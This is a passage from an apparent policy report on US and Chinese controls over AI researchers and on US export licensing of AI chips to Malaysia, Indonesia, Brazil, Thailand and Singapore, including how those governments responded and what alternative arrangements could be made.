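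The share of recruits who stay away has a limited effect on the break-even point, which falls to $125 million per theft if the share is 5 per cent and rises to $500 million if it is 20 per cent. If 40 of the 100 lost recruits join Chinese competitors, and the United States counts their work there as an equal loss, the cost rises to $700 million and the break-even point to $350 million.

The harm from a theft could vary by far more than that. Linwei Ding's files may have been worth almost nothing to China if, as his lawyer said, he never passed them on. A copy of the weights of the best American model could save a rival an entire training run, or give an army abilities it could not otherwise get. The number of thefts stopped is just as uncertain. If the rule stops only one theft every five years, each would have to do $2.5 billion of harm to justify the rule. And if thieves tend to be citizens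 or permanent residents, as Ding was, a rule on foreign staff may stop none, in which case it would not be justified however much harm a theft does.

So the sum depends mainly on how much harm the rule prevents, which is the number that nobody has measured.

The same arithmetic favours narrow rules. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 recruits would have jobs that let them copy model weights, and the rule applies only to them. If it puts off a tenth of them, the country loses five researchers, or $25 million. The rule pays for itself if it stops one theft worth that much. This assumes that the other 950 don't feel unwelcome too. The study of the NIH investigations suggests that some would, since scientists became more cautious even at universities with no known case. A narrow rule therefore needs to state clearly whom it doesn't cover.

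### The missing half of the evidence

All these studies count lost papers, citations, students or jobs. None counts thefts prevented or weapons delayed, which is understandable because espionage is secret, unlike published papers. The research can therefore show only that restrictions cause losses, which supporters of controls never denied.

The little evidence on the China Initiative's benefits does not show that they were large. Aghion and colleagues note that only a small share of the cases included a charge of economic espionage. Many involved scientists who had failed to disclose a Chinese post or grant while taking federal money. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, found scant evidence that the campaign had uncovered enough wrongdoing to justify the harm it did. He edits the journal *Science* and speaks for people who were harmed. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics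 of health research, reports that the NIH's director later acknowledged that the government's actions had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers.

A count of convictions leaves out thefts that people decided not to attempt. The fear that drove honest scientists away from Chinese partners may also have deterred a few dishonest ones. The government could learn more about this than it has published, for example by asking AI companies to report attempted thefts in confidence. It could also compare companies that record file copying and check whether employees have second jobs with companies that don't.

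The studies also cover short periods, ending in 2021, and mostly other sciences. Research projects take years, so the full loss may not have appeared yet. But Chinese and American scientists may also have found new partners since then. The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019 and that Chinese researchers have since built up their links with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others. America is still China's largest partner.

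### Has China paid for its travel controls?

No published study seems to have measured this cost, which is unsurprising because the first reports that leading AI staff at private companies needed approval to travel appeared only in May 2026. Jia and Aghion each needed about three years of papers to detect the effects of the American measures. China also hasn't published a list of the people affected, so an outsider could not easily compare them with anyone else.

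The most likely harm to China is that fewer Chinese researchers will come home. A researcher in California considering a job in Hangzhou now has to ask whether she could leave China again, even to visit family abroad. China has a lot to lose, because the 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience, most of whom are now in China, are the most cited group in Hoover's new count.

The Chinese government may think its controls are worth the drawbacks. About three in ten of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up outside China, and requiring approval for travel could keep some future authors from doing the same. China also trains so many researchers at home that it can risk discouraging some of those abroad. The United States cannot do this as easily, because 38 per cent of its top AI researchers come from Chinese universities.

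The first sign of a cost would probably be fewer experienced researchers returning from American companies. If their number does not fall through 2027 and 2028 while the approvals remain in force, the approvals are a weaker deterrent than one would expect.

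## How export-control rules treat middle-income countries, and how they respond

Unlike limits a country places on its own researchers, US limits on chip exports to Malaysia put much of the burden on another country, but the US government still needs Malaysian officials to help catch smugglers. Those officials could instead buy from China and stop checking where American servers go. Since January 2025, the US government has tried three approaches to countries in this position, each with different demands and rewards.

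### Quotas under the Diffusion Rule

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which the rule softened by sorting countries into three tiers. The eighteen favoured allies were in the top tier, China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier, and all other countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, were in the middle.

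A buyer in the middle tier could order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national quota of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government could double that quota by agreeing with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with America's. A local company that met strict security standards could apply for trusted status, which let it buy up to 320,000 H100s over two years outside the quota.

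The rule also restricted American cloud companies. A company with trusted status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent of it in any one middle-tier country.

SIA (2025), the American chipmakers' trade association, objected to a "country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products regardless of their intended use. Any quota costs its members money, but a national quota does treat a hospital's chips and a Chinese tenant's chips alike, and the exemption for small orders only partly solved that problem.

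The decision in May 2025 not to enforce the rule created an opening for Chinese companies outside China, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips in these years. Nobody knows whether the quotas would have persuaded their governments to cooperate.

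### Selling the whole package

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries or regions. The government supports selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The aim is for other countries to build on American technology before they build on Chinese technology.

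The program requires very little of a foreign government beyond a buyer in its country. It guarantees little in return, because the packages still have to comply with export controls. A Thai ministry might get cheap finance for an American data centre and then have to wait for BIS to license the chips.

The appeal of a package of American models on an American cloud depends on what a country wants. Indonesia might welcome a working system that comes with financing. Brazil wants its own supercomputer and its own Portuguese-language models, so the package would leave it with much of the foreign dependence it was trying to avoid.

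The policy also conflicts with the president's other statements. In November 2026 he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, which The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) criticises. An American cloud company can hardly plan a site in Batam if it doesn't know whether Washington will subsidise or tax it.

### A licence for five countries

The November 2026 rule's licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore also covers transfers of advanced chips within each country. The rule has no quotas. BIS decides case by case, weighing American security and foreign policy, the country's own controls and its help with enforcement.

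A company's chances therefore depend partly on its government. A careful operator in Jakarta may have to wait for a licence because Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law. The operator can only lobby for one, and the rules are probably meant in part to encourage such lobbying. But BIS has announced what it will consider without saying how much is enough, so a government can't tell which reforms would get its companies licences.

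Some other countries that need licences start from a better position. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes approval for the United Arab Emirates and for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States drew up because of security and missile-technology concerns. The presumption doesn't apply to countries that are also under an arms embargo. Kazakhstan is in D:1, so a data centre in Almaty can expect approval unless there is a problem, while one in Kuala Lumpur gets no presumption either way. This is an odd result for Malaysia, which has never been in either group, although it makes some sense because most reported diversion has gone through Southeast Asia.

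Washington could limit exports of other kinds of chips to a country that tolerates evasion, or move it to a more restricted group in the American system, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). It could also restrict imports from that country. Malaysia sells a lot of electronics to the United States, so import restrictions might hurt it more than losing some data centres.

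To use the exemption for buyers with American headquarters or parent companies, the supplier only has to send BIS a monthly report on who is involved, what was shipped and where it went.

| | Diffusion Rule | AI Exports Program | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked of governments | Closer alignment, in return for a larger quota | Little beyond buying | Working export controls and help with enforcement |
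| Offered to them | A known quota | Finance for American packages | A chance of a licence |
| Small orders | Free up to about 1,700 H100s a year | Usual licence rules | Licence needed, with few exceptions |
| US cloud companies | Limits on how much they could put abroad | Likely sellers of the packages | Exempt if the supplier reports |
| Status | Never enforced | Set up in 2025 | In force since 19 November 2026 |

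A university in São Paulo would not have needed a licence to buy 64 H100s under the Diffusion Rule, but now it seems to need one. The new rule is worse for small local buyers than the old one but better for American cloud companies, and it sets no ceiling on how much a country may eventually import.

### Two orders for the same chips

Suppose a Malaysian operator and an American cloud company each order 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor, and neither has Chinese customers.

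The American company's supplier ships the chips and reports the sale by the first business day of the next month, while the Malaysian company's supplier applies for a licence. Nobody knows yet how long BIS will take, but Matthias Hendrichs, the Singapore adviser, told CNA he expected "delays of months" for new projects.

Delay is expensive for a company that has borrowed to build. For example, if the Malaysian operator owed $100 million on its empty building at 8 per cent interest (both figures are invented), it would pay about $670,000 a month, or $4 million over six months, before earning any rent. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to allow for late or refused licences when deciding whether to finance a data centre. The operator may therefore pay more for its loan as well as paying it for longer.

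A Malaysian bank that needs computing power by the spring will probably sign with the American company. Neither supplier was going to help China, so in this example the exemption moves business to the American company without preventing any diversion. The American company must still obey the separate control on data centres with large Chinese tenants, so it couldn't simply take over ByteDance's contracts.

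Other Malaysians may benefit from the exemption. Builders won a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data-centre contracts in 2026. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, says the builders it follows work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that Kenanga expects little harm to these builders. A landlord who houses an American company's chips should also be safe, because the exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips, not on who owns the building. Malaysia would keep the construction work and the rent but lose some of its chance to own cloud companies.

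About 30 per cent of the 8.4 gigawatts in Malaysia's signed power agreements is linked to companies with American headquarters, according to The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'*. It is less clear who will use the rest.

### How much could the licences cost?

The bank Natixis estimates that 32 per cent of the working data-centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has Chinese-linked owners or tenants. Operators don't publish lists of their tenants, so Natixis couldn't identify all of them. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. Natixis estimates the share at above 45 per cent for Malaysia and Thailand and about 15 per cent for Singapore.

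Many of these data centres would lose money if their rentals fell much. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) cites a calculation that the owner of a B200 cluster bought mostly with debt must rent it out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs. An operator that has rented out 95 per cent of its cluster would fall to 75 per cent, and start losing money, if it lost a tenant renting a fifth of the cluster. Banks from the region have provided at least 31 per cent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for its data centres since 2023, so they would bear some of the losses.

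The bank CIMB expects a much milder effect on the Malaysian economy as a whole. In its worst case, growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so even that reduction would be hard to notice.

That seems small for an industry that made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). This is partly because companies spend the money years after approval, if at all. Imported servers also add nothing to GDP when a company buys them, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports.

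CIMB's worst case may understate the risk. It assumes a six-month disruption to data-centre operations and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. An operator that BIS forbids to serve its main Chinese tenant loses that tenant for much longer.

### Malaysia agrees to comply

Malaysia had started to help before November. In July 2025, it began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Its trade ministry promised "strict legal action" against anyone who broke the law, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

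The permit did Malaysia little harm. The Sun's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reports that the investment bank MIDF expected "zero impact" on local data centres, because the rule covered only chips leaving the country. Operators could still rent chips to Chinese companies. MIDF hoped the permit would placate Washington, but Malaysia was on the list sixteen months later.

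Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" after the new rule took effect, and added that Malaysia had not approved the suspected shipments. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host or serve any of them. Malaysia was now acting on an American blacklist inside its own borders, which goes well beyond checking exports.

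It is harder for Malaysia to find out who its data centres serve. It plans a law that would make operators disclose their electricity use and their imports of chips subject to American export controls. But the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, admitted that his ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Most operators have promised their customers confidentiality, and a company that only rents out space may not know who uses the machines.

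Operators also have a reason not to disclose their tenants, because an honest list could become evidence against them. BIS now claims that some of these rentals were already illegal under its older rule, and advises companies that broke it to report themselves, as Holland & Knight notes. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, suggests a secure and confidential reporting system. That system would need a US promise about how investigators could use the answers, because without one operators would be unwise to answer fully.

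### Indonesia and Brazil ask to talk

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, reminded Washington that her country was a friend as well as a non-aligned state. The government also said its use of AI chips broke no international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026).

Ten days later she was more conciliatory. Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) sets out her plan. Indonesian ministries would agree on a common position, data centres would identify their customers and ask what they use the computers for, and the government would ask Washington to keep supplying companies that follow the rules. Asking about use goes further than the ownership checks BIS expects, but so far it is only a request to the operators.

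By then the practical effects had gone beyond what the law required. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had told buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries that their orders could not ship yet, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Pontianak Post's *NVIDIA Tahan Chip, Proyek AI Indonesia Terancam Mandek* (2026). Meutya said her ministry had received no official notice of this. A supplier that fears a penalty may pause all sales, including those BIS would approve.

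Indonesia's enforcement record is also hard to judge from outside. A senior official told The Straits Times that police had searched the local Megaspeed office earlier in the year and found server racks but no chips. The police said they had received a request from the FBI but had not searched anything, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). BIS will have to decide how these conflicting accounts affect its view of Indonesia's cooperation.

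Brazil's government responded calmly, saying the rule was "not a prohibition" but a requirement for authorisation, and set up a task force under two ministers to study the effects. But ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, complained of unequal competition with American subsidiaries and warned that universities could suffer too, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026).

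It is not clear why Brazil is on the list. Exame reports that the American government listed it because Brazilian data centres are growing fast and Huawei has a cloud business there, and that Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule gives no explanation, and that the most likely one is a data-centre complex under construction at the port of Pecém, which has links to ByteDance. If Pecém is the reason, the control on data centres with Chinese tenants would already cover it, and requiring every Brazilian university to get a licence adds little.

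Singapore shows what a rich state with a strong customs service can do. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but he offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. The day after BIS announced the rule, a Singaporean minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on "continued trusted access", according to HeadTopics. Indonesia wants similar access but has far less to support its case.

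None of these governments threatened to turn to China, but this is only modest evidence of goodwill, because their companies were about to apply for licences and the rule was less than a month old. A better test will come after mid-February, when operators without licences are supposed to stop serving their large Chinese customers. Sending away lawful tenants costs a government rent and tax revenue, whereas stopping smugglers costs it little.

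### Could they buy Chinese chips instead?

Adam Bin Mohamed Rahim, an analyst at RHB, another Malaysian bank, thinks cloud companies may respond by buying from several chip suppliers. Buying from AMD wouldn't help them much, because it is also American and its advanced chips need the same licences, so the real alternative is Huawei.

Huawei doesn't make enough chips to fill Malaysia's planned data centres. Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of them. At the efficiency of Huawei's own site in Inner Mongolia, that much power would run Huawei chips equivalent to about 5.9 million H100s, more than six times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Much of the Malaysian capacity will never hold AI chips, but filling even a tenth of it would take two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies are already waiting for those chips.

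Buying Huawei's chips also carries a political risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using its advanced Ascend chips might be breaking American export law, because Huawei probably had them made with American technology and without a licence. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office soon withdrew the remarks. If Exame is right about why Brazil is on the list, even hosting Huawei's cloud business can make it harder for a country to buy from Nvidia.

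The threat to switch to Chinese chips is therefore weak for now, but it will grow stronger if Huawei solves its memory problem. A government that expects to need Chinese chips in 2029 has a reason to stay on good terms with Huawei today, regardless of what it tells Washington.

Anyone can download a good Chinese open-weight model and run it without a licence on Nvidia chips already in the country. Chinese models account for 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, but its customers are mostly developers who can switch models quickly. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft, and the total doesn't separate out use in middle-income countries such as Brazil or Malaysia. The 61 per cent share therefore shows that Chinese models are good enough for a lot of paid work, but it doesn't show that middle-income countries have chosen them.

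The United States has much more leverage over chips than over models. If it threatens to withhold a model, a Malaysian company can probably find a substitute that is a few months behind, but if it withholds chips, the company may have to wait years for Huawei to supply an alternative. Washington therefore has good reason to offer lasting agreements while its chips are still hard to replace, and Malaysia has good reason to ask for such agreements before it has given all its cooperation and received nothing in return.

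### Trusted status for local companies

The simplest improvement would be to let a Malaysian or Brazilian company earn the exemption that Amazon gets automatically. In 2024 BIS created a similar special status for data centres, which its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes as a way to supply "trusted end users" that meet certain conditions. BIS abolished the status in November 2026, in the same rule that listed the five countries, though a more general trusted-buyer scheme remains.

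One rich country, the United Arab Emirates, still has a list of preapproved companies, and transactions between them need no licence under the new requirement. A similar list could probably work in Malaysia, at least for companies willing to accept inspections.

The company would get its chips on time and could borrow more cheaply. The United States would get inspections, a count of the chips and regular reports on who uses them. BIS (2026) already requires some of this before H200-class chips can go to China.

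The Megaspeed case shows the limits of inspection. Officials checked the company's chips on site in June 2025, and the United States blacklisted the company in November 2026. A visit shows only which machines are in the room that day. To learn more, inspectors would have to come back without warning, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and check that the chips were running.

Trusted status would also have to go to whoever controls the chips. In Southeast Asia, 84 per cent of data centres rent space to customers who install their own servers, according to Natixis, so certifying the operator would give very little assurance about what its customers do.

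### Agreements between governments

Giving companies trusted status doesn't fix the weak export-control laws that BIS counts against Indonesia and Thailand, but an agreement between governments could. Under such an agreement, Indonesia would pass a proper law, share its customs records and admit American inspectors. In return, BIS would presume approval for Indonesian buyers, answer applications within a fixed time and give notice before changing the terms.

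Both sides could check much of this. Indonesia could track how long BIS takes to answer applications and what share it refuses. The United States could compare Indonesian and Chinese customs records of the server trade, as Epoch AI did for Malaysia. A growing gap between the two would be a reason to investigate, but a small one wouldn't rule out smuggling, because smugglers can declare servers as something else.

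Indonesia could start counting its AI chips without waiting for Washington, and it needs that count before it can promise to account for them. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at CSIS Indonesia, says the government should find out how many AI chips the country imports, who uses them and which data centres run them.

Washington can abandon such agreements, as it did the Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian minister would therefore be wise to ask for the benefits early, such as licences for several years of chips at once, rather than a promise of good treatment later.

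### A guarantee for models

Countries that mainly want to use AI would gain more from a promise about access to models. The United States could promise not to cut off ordinary customers in a partner country without, say, six months' notice. The partner would require companies that buy large amounts of access to prove who owns them, which would help prevent distillation.

Customers would notice a broken promise within minutes, but enforcing the promise is not easy. The Commerce Secretary's June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, and no American official would agree to wait six months if a model turned out to be dangerous.

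A narrower guarantee might be realistic, since the June shutdown spared Anthropic's older models. The United States could promise continued access only to models that had been on sale for a year, or that were no more capable than the best open model. It would give up very little, since a spy could get similar abilities elsewhere. A hospital in Penang would know that its software would still work next month, though perhaps not as well.

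### A say in the rules

BIS had a fair reason to put the November rule into force before taking comments. If it had announced the five-country requirement three months in advance, buyers in Johor could have used that time to stockpile chips. The same concern doesn't apply to the standards for carrying out the rule, such as what counts as an adequate customer check or a well-run export-control system. BIS could agree on those standards with the countries that have to meet them, and publish its reasons when it rejects a proposal so that those countries could tell whether BIS had considered it.

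Under this rule, existing data centres with large Chinese tenants need their licences by mid-February, only about four weeks after comments close on 19 January.
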